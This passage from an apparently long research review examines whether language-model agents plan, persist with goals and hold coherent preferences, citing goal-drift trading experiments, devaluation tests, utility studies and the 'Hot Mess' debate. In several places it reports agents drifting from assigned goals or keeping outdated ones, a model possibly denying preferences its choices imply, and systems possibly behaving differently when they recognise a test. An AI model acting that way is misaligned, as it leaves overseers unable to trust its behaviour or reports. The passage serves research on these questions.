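With a prompt that simply stated the goal, drift after 30 quarters ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. In the profit version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted more than the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. A firmer prompt, which told the agent to ignore everything except its goal, reduced drift in every case, with the largest relative reductions in the two stronger models. This looks more like guessing what an employer wants than losing a goal. The emails came from the fund's own stakeholders and worked best when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for example towards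 pension funds.

A harder test gave the agent two goals in sequence. It had to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion, detect this on its own, and then switch to low emissions. The researchers also measured drift through inaction, which is how far the agent failed to sell shares left over from the first phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, even after a first phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (word-pieces). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. All four models drifted more after longer first phases, and they drifted more by keeping old shares than by buying the wrong new ones.

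A longer first phase puts more text between the prompt and the decision, but it also gives the agent more examples of itself pursuing the other goal. To separate these effects, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance alone explains little of it. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's actions with a meaningless sentence. The more often this sentence appeared, the more the agents failed to act on their goal, presumably because they copied it instead of trading. Models that drifted more in the original experiment also tended to do worse in this one, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence for pattern-matching only suggestive.

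This matters for persistence as well as for drift. Under pressure alone, an agent that buys low-emission shares in the first quarter can keep to its goal for the next 29 quarters by repeating what it did before. It has to change its behavior only when the test includes the switch.

### Taking over from an agent that had drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models. Their score depends on what the agent is holding at the time, so an agent that recovers can return to zero:

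drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned holdings − misaligned holdings) / total budget

A fund with 80% of its budget in aligned shares and 20% in misaligned ones scores 0.2. Under direct pressure, with profit as the goal, every model except GPT-4o mini kept a score of zero for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations.

The researchers then had each newer model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and continue it for ten more quarters. The system prompt still stated the original goal, but the record showed the agent pursuing the other one. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions without announcing it. In a third, a user message directly contradicted the system prompt. The table summarises the results.

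| Model | Continuing the drifted run | After the prompt changes | When a user contradicts the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returns to the stated goal | Adopts the new goal | Follows the prompt in every run |
| GPT-5-mini | Returns to the stated goal | Adopts the new goal | Follows the prompt in every run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopts the drift | Adopts the new goal | Mostly follows the user |
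| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Identifies the goal but pursues it poorly | Adopts the new goal | Mostly follows the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Inconsistent | Keeps the old goal | Mostly follows the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Identifies the goal but pursues it poorly | Usually adopts the new goal | Follows the prompt more often than the standard version |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopts the drift | Keeps the old goal | Follows the prompt more than any other non-GPT model |

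A language model's parameters don't change during a run like this, so at every step it has to get its goal from the prompt and the record so far. When a model continues its own loyal run, the prompt and the record point to the same goal, so nobody can tell which one is guiding it. The takeover puts them in conflict. GPT-5.1 then followed the prompt, while Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model followed the record, which suggests that these two models' earlier loyalty had depended at least partly on a history of loyal actions.

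The rewritten prompt reveals the same dependence from the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept buying high-profit shares after its instructions had changed. In the pressure test, a tendency to carry on as before would have earned it a perfect score. (The pressure also changed direction in this test and now favoured profit, which may have contributed.)

A model that adopts the drift could still be planning. A human manager who takes over a fund that has bought green shares for seven years, to public praise, might reasonably conclude that the policy has changed. A planner that drew the same conclusion would pursue the new goal competently. A model that states the right goal but doesn't act on it looks less like a planner. When the goal changed after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the other models put new money into the right shares but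 kept the old ones. In one run, Qwen3-235B, which had managed the fund from the start, described two of its old holdings as poor performers that it ought to sell, then kept them because nobody had ordered it to sell.

Ambiguous instructions explain some of this. GPT-5-mini struggled when the prompt didn't say that money already invested counted as part of the budget, but consistently returned to its goal when the prompt made this clear. The clearer wording made little difference for most other models.

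Another confound is that developers train models to give the system prompt priority over later messages. A model that simply follows the first instruction it gets would keep to its goal without any planning. This could explain the two GPT models' results, but not those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ignored 30 quarters of indirect pressure yet gave way to a direct request from a user.

The takeover results may not carry over to other tasks. All the runs under pressure continued the same GPT-4o mini history, with ten random seeds per model. In a second environment, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency-room queue, most models recovered well from a drifted history. Menon and colleagues suggest this may be because the task is simpler. An agent can order the queue by applying one rule, whatever the previous agent did.

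On ordinary work, agents now stay on task for a long time. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) had coding agents build browser games over several hours and about a thousand model calls, and judged whether their late work still served the request. No agent drifted, and Kimi K3 scored 96.1% on keeping to the goal, or 99.3% excluding violations of the working rules. The agents departed from their original plans, but nearly always for work that still served the goal, often because someone had approved additions to the game. Departing from a plan is therefore a poor measure of drift. And if nearly every agent keeps to its goal on such tasks, those tasks can't show which agents plan.

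### Forgetting a goal and failing to act on it

An agent that drifts from its goal may have lost the goal, or it may still be able to state it but no longer act on it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, distinguished these cases by copying conversations. A user first gave the model a lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then talked about related things for several turns. Zhu and Yuan continued one copy with the next request, and in another they asked the model to restate the rule.

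Seven models failed 79 of 875 tests, and in 70 of those failures the model could restate the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the other models could restate the rule in a similar share of theirs, 27 of 32. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that use tools, where information may still be available to the model but no longer reliably controls what it does.

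A model that breaks a rule it can still recall hasn't necessarily abandoned the rule. A response also counted as a failure if it followed the rule but didn't fully answer the request. In a longer test of the other six models, the models remembered every numerical rule after 50 turns but complied with only 79.2% of them, and all five failures involved miscounting. Someone who promises to write 100 words can miscount and write 105 while still trying to keep the promise. These rules also concerned how to answer, and a model can follow such rules without having any further goal.

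*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that agents can fail to use what they have worked out. It studied three models that often went in circles while navigating small mazes. The researchers trained a simple statistical readout to estimate, from the network's internal activity, how good each move would be. In 34% to 58% of positions, depending on the model, the readout identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. In less than 2%, the model chose the best move but the readout did not identify it. So the information needed for a good choice was often present in the network. This doesn't prove that the model had evaluated the moves, because the readout may have combined facts about the maze that the network never combined.

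*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) tries to distinguish losing track of which object a goal refers to from dropping the commitment to the goal, by removing parts of an agent's scaffold. The agent played ARC-AGI-3 games, and ordinary code stored its plan. When Arjmandi removed the plan store, the rate at which the agent abandoned the plan rose from 0 to 100%, while the rate of errors about the object stayed at zero. But abandonment was measured against the plan that the complete system would have made. The reduced agent never saw that plan, so it would be surprising if it had followed it. The result also comes from two usable runs of one game, and no version of the agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs. Still, the result shows how completely an agent's commitment to a goal can depend on its scaffold.

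A model that loses track of details in a long context can also appear to drift from its goal. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, process up to 400 records one at a time and number each answer. Without interruptions, the count was correct in all 8,000 steps. When Serval inserted an irrelevant passage before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs. The instructions hadn't changed and the model kept processing records, so its goal may not have changed either. Repeated interruptions may also do more harm than the single long block of filler that Arike and colleagues used, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

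Serval also planted an error by adding ten to the count in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. This is a kind of persistence, but it comes from continuing the record. The model didn't reason at length before answering, and models that do may behave differently, as Sinha and colleagues found with planted errors in running totals.

Reminding the agent of the true count before each record corrected the planted error within two steps. Many scaffolds repeat the goal or the current plan at every step, which can make an agent look persistent even when it can't keep track of its task on its own. Reminders can also keep an agent following an outdated instruction. When a user cancelled a rule but the reminder stayed in place, the models that Zhu and Yuan tested kept applying the old rule in 74.3% of cases. Updating the reminder fixed this.

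### Persistence or repetition?

Psychologists faced a similar difficulty with animals. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food may be pressing because it expects food, or because the sight of the lever triggers the response. Either way, it presses equally often while the food is worth having, so experimenters make the food worthless to it. In the classic devaluation test, described in *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), they pair the food with an unpleasant injection of lithium chloride, then give the rat access to the lever again.

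If the rat presses because it expects the food, it should now press less. If it presses out of habit, it should keep pressing, since nothing has made the pressing itself unpleasant. Rats press less after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training, according to *Predictive representations* (2024). The lever must deliver nothing during the test, because otherwise even a rat pressing out of habit could learn from the bad food to stop.

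*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses an experiment in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for worthless outcomes more often than healthy people did. They also knew less about which response earned which outcome, which makes the result harder to interpret. People who don't know what a response earns can't decide to stop on the grounds that the outcome is worthless, so the test needs a separate check of that knowledge. Long training also doesn't reliably produce habits, since five attempts to do this in healthy people failed.

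Passing the test doesn't require planning. *Predictive representations* points out that an animal could store a prediction of what usually follows each action and look up what those outcomes are currently worth. It would then stop pressing for the spoiled food without working anything out step by step. To rule this out, experimenters can change which actions lead to which outcomes while keeping the outcomes themselves the same. A planner can combine the new connection with what it already knows, but the stored predictions will be out of date.

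*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a small grid-world experiment in which a language-model agent showed something like a habit. The agent always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door, but it was also drawn to keys that opened nothing, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in games. One version of the test offered two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it. Preferring that path adds no steps, so a planner could do it too. The test would be better if the path with the useless key were longer.

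### A devaluation test for a language-model agent

Schulz and Scheuber have proposed a version of this test for language models but have not run it. Researchers would use rewards to train two copies of a model, one briefly and one at length, to give certain responses to certain cues. They would then remove the value of one outcome, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the model that the outcome is now worthless. Finally, they would test both copies without feedback. A third copy would get a description of the training instead of the training itself. If it behaved like the trained copies, their behavior might come from what the model had already read about habits.

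That test looks for habits formed in training. The takeover experiments suggest that an agent can also develop something like a habit within a single conversation, by reading its own past actions. Researchers can test for this without training anything.

Suppose an agent buys ice for a fishing harbour. Its prompt gives a goal, to keep each day's catch cold at the lowest cost, and a usual method, to order 40 bags from the northern supplier each morning. After some weeks, the agent receives one of four messages, and every order gets the same neutral reply. The table shows what three kinds of system should do next.

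| Message | Planner | Habit | Literal instruction-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news of the same length | Orders as usual | Orders as usual | Orders as usual |
| No boats will sail today | Orders nothing | Orders as usual | Orders as usual |
| The northern supplier's bags now go to another town, and the southern supplier delivers here | Orders from the south | Orders from the north | Orders from the north |
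| "Don't order ice today," with no reason | Orders nothing, if it accepts the instruction | Orders as usual | Orders nothing |

The second message makes the ice worthless, and the third changes which action obtains it. The fourth shows whether the system is acting out of habit or obeying instructions literally. Qwen3-235B behaved like the instruction-follower when it refused to sell poor shares without an order, although a fund manager and an ice buyer may have different reasons for caution.

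The prompt has to state what the ice is for. If it only said "order 40 bags each morning", a planner might treat ordering as its goal and continue after the boats had stopped. The agent also shouldn't be able to succeed through a familiar association, and its training text probably contains many people who cancel orders when an event is off. The test could therefore split the news between two messages, so that the agent learns early on that boats sail only when the harbour lamp is working, and much later that the lamp has broken. Few texts connect a broken lamp with buying less ice.

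Researchers could score the agent by how much more often it orders after unrelated news than after news that makes the ice worthless. For example, after five mornings of ordering, it might order in 98% of runs after unrelated news and 8% after the lamp breaks, a difference of 90 percentage points. After 200 mornings, the figures might be 98% and 63%, a difference of only 35 points. Either copying or the longer context could explain the drop. To help separate them, researchers could run a control with equally long records in which the agent had bought varying amounts from various suppliers. If the difference stayed near 90 points there, copying would be the more likely explanation.

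When the agent orders ice it doesn't need, the researchers could ask it, in a copy of the conversation, what the ice is for and whether the boats will sail. If it can't answer, it has forgotten something or failed to connect the two messages. If it answers correctly and still orders the ice, it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. They should also run the test with and without a scaffold that repeats the goal and the usual method every morning. Repeating the method could make an agent that plans seem to act from habit, and reminders of the goal could make a habit-driven agent seem to plan.

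An agent that passed would have shown only that it can plan when buying ice. The result would be a sign of integration only if it recurred in tasks such as routing and timetabling, each with its own history of repeated actions. Even then, each domain could have its own planner, because persistence describes how an agent behaves within a single task.

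## Does it pursue the same ends in different settings?

Evidence that skills are merging has to connect different domains, and consistent aims might do that. If one process plans a town's deliveries, building work and evacuation, and is given the same goal for each, all three plans should show the same priorities.

Researchers use the word "coherence" for several kinds of consistency, and a system can have one without the others:

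- *Choices that fit one ranking.* An assistant that prefers a cheap plan to a fast one, and a fast one to a scenic one, also prefers the cheap plan to the scenic one.
- *Actions that serve the same end in different settings.* The assistant saves money when it routes vans and also when it hires builders.
- *Failures that repeat.* The assistant attempts the same sum thirty times and gives the same wrong answer each time.

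Integration predicts shared ends across settings. Rankings and repeated failures are easier to measure, though, so most of the published evidence is about them.

### Some goal fits any behaviour

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. We can always find one that a system maximises. For example, if a delivery program sends its van north on Monday and south on Tuesday, then leaves it in the depot on Wednesday, it maximises a function that gives that exact sequence a utility of 1 and every other sequence a utility of 0. This description is useless for predicting what the van will do on Thursday.

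Contradictions can disappear in the same way. If someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, no ranking of the three drinks fits those choices. But a ranking does fit if "tea when the alternative is coffee" and "tea when the alternative is juice" count as different outcomes. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) cites the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs for the point that such rankings are easy to construct, and argues that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases.

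Consistency is informative once researchers decide in advance what counts as an outcome. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and tossing a coin for each pair would produce a consistent ranking about once in 10 million tries. So a good fit to a ranking of ten outcomes fixed in advance is very unlikely to be luck.

Consistent choices across settings could come from something much simpler than a planner. Any process that scores each option separately and picks the higher score will be consistent, even if the score is the number of letters in the option's description. Consistency is evidence of planning only if the candidate goals are few, were chosen before the experiment, and concern results that the system can bring about in more than one way.

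### Asking models what they prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer. The events came from a fixed list of 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and the models could answer only "A" or "B". Some models favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers presented the pairs in both orders and combined the answers.

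They then fitted a utility model to the choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ, and a variance σ² because the answers vary. The probability that a model picks x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The function Φ turns a gap measured in standard deviations into a probability. If a kayak has an average utility of 0 and a horse has 1, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will pick the horse 84% of the time. If the gap were 0.2, the predicted probability would be 58%.

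The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, like the one with the three drinks. Cycles made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of them. This is good evidence that the large models' answers follow a fairly stable ranking. But a model could get such a ranking by rating how favourably people usually write about each event, without working out what the event would lead to.

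Some of the study's other experiments come closer to planning. One used gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. A system that weighs outcomes by their probability should value this gamble halfway between its two results. Larger models were better at weighing outcomes this way, whether or not the question stated the probabilities. In one case where it didn't, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of its utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances.

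In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value some situations as a means to others. They built 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. Suppose one start leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other only 20%. If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, a system that values the starts for where they lead should value them at 7 and 2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

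High ratings for both hard work and the promotions it can lead to suggest that a model is developing goal-directed planning. However, the model could have learned the two ratings separately, because people write approvingly of both. If it is planning, then after reading that a company awards promotions by lottery, it should value hard work there less but value promotions as much as before.

Consistent answers might also depend on how the researchers ask. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the request, relabelling the options and placing the questions after long extracts from software projects. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. But the 500 outcomes range from an asteroid devastating the Earth to a gift of $10, and two rankings that agree on such extremes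 will correlate strongly even if they order many similarly valued outcomes differently.

### Changing the options by degrees

Ajayi and colleagues looked for inconsistent preferences among similar outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from the earlier study and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable, with the original in the middle. One ladder might run from a deep recession to a very mild one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people revised some of them, and GPT-5.5 helped to remove those with a doubtful order, which left 100 ladders.

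The researchers compared every version with 30 fixed statements from outside its ladder, 20 times each, and recorded how often the model chose the version. This gave 3,000 curves of seven points for each model. A curve passes if the share of wins never falls as the versions improve. For example, a curve of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% would pass, but it would fail if the 65% were 48%. The table shows the percentage of curves that passed for the models tested both with and without reasoning before the answer.

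| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than scale. The smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and the middle-sized model did best with or without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that training small models to imitate larger ones makes their preferences more consistent. The evidence that reasoning helps comes mostly from this family. Reasoning made little difference to Nemotron-3-Super and Claude Opus 4.6, and GLM-4.5-Hybrid did worse with it.

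When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 with reasoning directly which version was better, its answers matched the ladder's order 99.4% of the time. Yet in about four curves out of ten, it chose an improved version less often than a worse one against the same rival. These failures therefore can't be due to confusion about which version is better.

Part of the gap between these results and a cycle rate below 1% comes from the scoring. A curve has six steps and fails if it falls at any of them. If each step had the same independent chance of going wrong, a pass rate of 58.6% would mean that about 9% of steps went wrong, and 74.3% about 5%. Neighbouring versions are also much harder to tell apart than two events drawn at random from 500. The models still mostly followed the ladders. Averaged across all 16 model set-ups, the closest curve that never fell explained 93% of the variation in the win rates.

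The pass rate has a weakness in the other direction too, because a flat curve passes. A model that would always rather cure a sick child than own any car will show a win rate of 0% for all seven versions of the car. That preference is reasonable, but the flat curve gives little evidence of whether the model's preferences respond to the car's quality. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score but also unusually flat curves. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves passed but only 58.0% showed a statistically reliable trend, so at least 22% passed without one. It had also written the ladders, which might have given it an advantage.

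Together, the two studies suggest that large models have a broad ranking that holds up well for very different outcomes and less well for similar ones. A planner needs finer distinctions to choose between routes or timetables that differ only slightly. Neither study settles whether language models have values of their own.

### From stated preferences to actions

A model that says it would prefer an outcome may do nothing to bring it about. Mazeika and colleagues mainly collected stated preferences, but they also asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option to which they had given the highest utility more than 60% of the time. If there were ten paintings, chance would give 10%, so the two kinds of answer are clearly related. But naming a painting is still only a statement, because the model didn't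 have to find the painting or give up something else to save it.

In experiments on goal drift within one long task, some models could identify their fund's goal but traded poorly in pursuit of it. Rankings of stated preferences would not reveal this gap between identifying a goal and pursuing it well.

A better test would measure what a system gives up for the same end in several kinds of work. Suppose one client asks for help with deliveries, building work and catering. The researchers decide in advance to test for a single goal, which is to keep down the total of money spent and a fixed price for each hour of delay. They don't tell the system the price. In the delivery task, the system pays a $15 toll to save an hour but refuses a $30 one, so its price for an hour is between $15 and $30. If it has the same goal in the other tasks, it should pay $12 in overtime to finish an hour sooner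 but refuse to pay $40.

If the prediction holds in all three, the system is making the same trade-off in different settings. If it pays up to $5 to save an hour in deliveries and up to $90 in building, separate habits are more likely, provided that an hour's delay costs the client about the same in each. Because only one price is unknown, it is hard to fit a goal to whatever the system did.

Even a successful prediction could have a simple cause, because all three skills might use a typical hourly wage that the model had read about. To check for this, the researchers could add a fact that changes the value of time without mentioning money, such as that the client must leave the country on Friday. A planner should work out what that means for every job, while separate skills that share a remembered wage would carry on as before, unless each had its own rule for urgent work.

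### Failures that repeat and failures that scatter

When a system fails to do what its users want, it may be pursuing some other end competently, or it may not be pursuing any end well. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to tell these apart by running the same model on the same task many times. They split its error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the target, and variance measures how far the separate results scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

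error-incoherence = variance / error

The table works this out for three systems whose target is a score of 1.

| Results | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 or 1, equally often | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 or 1.5, equally often | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The first two systems have the same average, but one fails the same way every time while the other fails only half the time. The measure describes the make-up of the error rather than its size, so a system can become both more accurate and more error-incoherent.

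On a single pass/fail test, error-incoherence necessarily rises as a system improves. If the system passes with probability p, its bias² is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so the error-incoherence, which is variance's share of the total, is p. If a coding agent goes from passing a test 10% of the time to passing it 40% of the time, its error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.4, regardless of what happens inside it.

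With several tests, the measure does add information. An agent that passes each of two tests half the time has an error-incoherence of 0.5. An agent that always passes one and fails the other has the same average score but an error-incoherence of 0.

Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually at least 30 times per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science and general knowledge, software repairs checked by automatic tests, and questions about AI safety. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the split suited to probabilities, and other versions gave much the same pattern.

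Their firmest result is that error-incoherence grew with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting where they could calculate it. To check whether this was only because harder questions take longer, they split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had clearly higher error-incoherence. However, instructing models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Claude Sonnet 4.

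Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Pass/fail scoring may help explain the difference. A small model may get hard questions wrong nearly every time, while a larger one sometimes gets them right, which makes its errors less regular. On easy questions, the larger model may have only a few persistent mistakes left.

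Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts. For example, if bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging three independent attempts cuts the variance to 0.1 and error-incoherence to 0.5. Averaging is easy for exam questions but rarely possible when an agent takes actions it can't undo, such as sending an email or moving money.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that a system could still pursue a badly chosen goal that its developers trained into it.

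### Objections and replies

RobertM (2026) sharply criticized the paper in a February post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM objected that the technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent, while a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as extremely incoherent even though it is rarely wrong. RobertM also thought the results on scale leaned against the paper's conclusion. For example, in tests of Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest.

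One of the paper's authors replied that the word had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more exact. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout. Sohl-Dickstein, another author, argued that the measure rose with intelligence in two of the three settings where the paper compared systems of different ability. He also argued that scatter would be reassuring even in the example of tiny errors, because any goal such a model pursued without being trained to would differ between copies of the model and from one moment to the next.

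His count of two settings out of three is weaker than it sounds. One is a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI systems by intelligence and coherence, and the other used small networks on an artificial problem. The paper's revised summary describes the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent, which seems right. It also makes clear that the measure is separate from how consistent a model's successes are. This matters a great deal for detecting planners, because if a planner nearly always succeeded, the evidence of it would be mainly in its successes.

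*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* criticizes the finding about reasoning length on different grounds. It points out that a short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one can make any of them look plausible. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. It is also possible that when a model happens to doubt its first idea, the doubt makes it both write more and settle on a less predictable answer.

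Under either explanation, the correlation is just as useful for predicting how failures will look on long tasks, but scattered answers are weaker evidence of how the model works inside. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* similarly objects that a single figure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

### Does a repeated failure reveal a goal?

A fixed heuristic can fail in the same way every time, so consistent failure doesn't prove that a system is pursuing the wrong goal. The separate routing skill in the evacuation example would bring every bus back to the depot on every attempt, because that is how delivery rounds end. Its error-incoherence would be close to zero, even though it would not represent the buses' purpose.

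A reader of RobertM's post mentioned an agent that had learned to travel to the right in a platform game instead of going for a coin. It repeatedly ran past the coin, which looks like pursuit of the wrong goal but could also be a habit of pressing the right-hand key. To find out which, researchers could block the path with a wall that the agent can get around only by first going left. An agent that plans to reach the right-hand end should turn back and go around, while one that has only the habit should keep pushing against the wall.

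Scattered failures also don't prove that a system lacks a planner. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface by always stepping in the steepest downhill direction. The training gave the networks a single objective, yet as they grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so scatter accounted for a larger share of the larger networks' errors. The researchers interpreted this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably. RobertM replied that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not from pursuing a different objective. Under either interpretation, a system could pursue the right objective and still make scattered errors.

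A capable planner may vary its actions on purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a strong opponent is to choose at random. A planner can also explore a new environment differently each time, or pick at random between two equally good routes. Measuring the final result instead of the moves would remove some of this variation, since the difference between two routes isn't an error if both get the ambulances to the hospital at one o'clock.

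Scattered failures are some evidence against a strong planner with a stable wrong goal. Another participant in the discussion reasoned that a system with that kind of planner and goal would normally know the best action for the goal and take it every time. A system that picked a new goal on each attempt would struggle with long tasks, because a later goal could lead it to undo earlier work.

That argument seems sound, but the experiments provide little relevant evidence. Most of the questions were multiple choice, where a wrong answer usually means the model didn't know something, and a planner can't make up for a missing fact about chemistry. The software repairs are more informative because the agent had to choose a series of actions, but a failure there might still come from misunderstanding the code. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones complete much longer tasks, so their remaining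 failures may be a different mix.

### Other reasons for consistent choices

If a system showed the same priorities in deliveries, building and catering, the consistency might come from the text it learned from, the character its developers gave it, or its recognition that someone was testing it, rather than from a single general planner.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models became more alike as the models grew, and they suspect that overlapping training text is the reason. Two companies' models don't share a planner, so agreement between them shows that shared text, or similar training, can produce similar preferences without one. The same could happen between skills inside one model. If most writing about business treats money as scarce, a routing skill and a hiring skill could each develop a preference for saving money independently.

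Ajayi and colleagues also suggest that the models may be reproducing contradictions in their training text. With reasoning on, an average of 89% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 43% of those about religion and 39% of those about personal freedom, two subjects on which people disagree more. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin, since the religion category has one ladder, personal freedom has three, and life and species has four.

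To avoid this confound, researchers would have to invent a priority that no text contains. They might tell the system that a certain client values blue vehicles arriving before red ones, then see whether it makes sensible sacrifices for this in routing, scheduling and buying. Preferences learned from text wouldn't help the system do this, but a planner could apply the new priority in all three settings at once.

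Developers train a model to behave like a particular assistant, often a careful, polite and honest one. Ajayi and colleagues describe research that treats this persona as a role the model plays, and other research suggesting that it corresponds to stable patterns inside the network. A cautious persona could choose the safest route, timetable and supplier. Those choices would be consistent because of a shared style, even if each skill did its own planning or none.

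Comparing a model before and after this training would help to show how much the persona contributes. Ajayi and colleagues tested one model that had only learned to continue text, GLM-4.5 Base, and the broad direction of its preferences seems to be there before the persona. A version's place on the ladder helped to predict the base model's choices for 99% of ladders, and the best-fitting curve that never fell explained 96% of the variation. Only 10.1% of its curves passed, against 79.5% for the finished GLM-4.5-Hybrid without reasoning, but that gap may overstate how much consistency later training creates. The low pass rate may be partly an effect of the scoring, because the researchers scored the base model from its exact probabilities, where a fall too small to change a sampled answer can still make a curve fail.

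Another check would be to change the persona a model is told to play while keeping the task the same. If a model told to play a reckless manager takes more risks in every domain, the persona explains its attitude to risk. But the model would still have to find a route or a timetable that suited a reckless manager. Succeeding at that in domains with little in common would be better evidence of planning than the attitude itself.

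Choosing between two unrelated events with a one-letter answer looks nothing like ordinary work, so a model could recognise the question as a test of its values and answer as a well-behaved assistant should. RobertM raises the more worrying possibility that a system with other aims could look "incoherent" but friendly while researchers measure it. In both cases, the answers would show how the system behaves in tests, but not necessarily how it behaves elsewhere.

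Mazeika and colleagues calculated utilities for GPT-4o which implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model might deny this preference if asked outright. Such an unflattering result counts against the idea that GPT-4o was skilfully managing its image in every answer, but it may have recognised direct questions about fairness as tests and missed the purpose of the separate comparisons used to calculate its utilities.

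Putting the questions after long extracts from software projects doesn't rule out recognition either, because the same artificial question still comes at the end. The trade-off would have to be part of the work. An agent booking vans could come across a cheaper but slower firm, without being asked what it prefers, and the researchers could infer its priorities from the booking. They could then compare those priorities with its answer to a direct question about cost and speed. If the two disagreed, the bookings would be the better guide to its aims. If they agreed in that task but not in building or catering, the answer would accurately describe how the model books vans, but there would be no sign yet that its other work shares the same aim.

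## How can a plan be found inside a network?

Most of the evidence so far comes from behaviour, and separate habits could nearly always produce the same behaviour as a planner. Researchers can also use several tools to look inside the network, where a plan should leave traces before the system acts on it.

Suppose a language model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", and the model has to write "an" first. Since "a" is much more common in English, the model can reliably get this right only if its choice of article depends on a noun it hasn't written yet.

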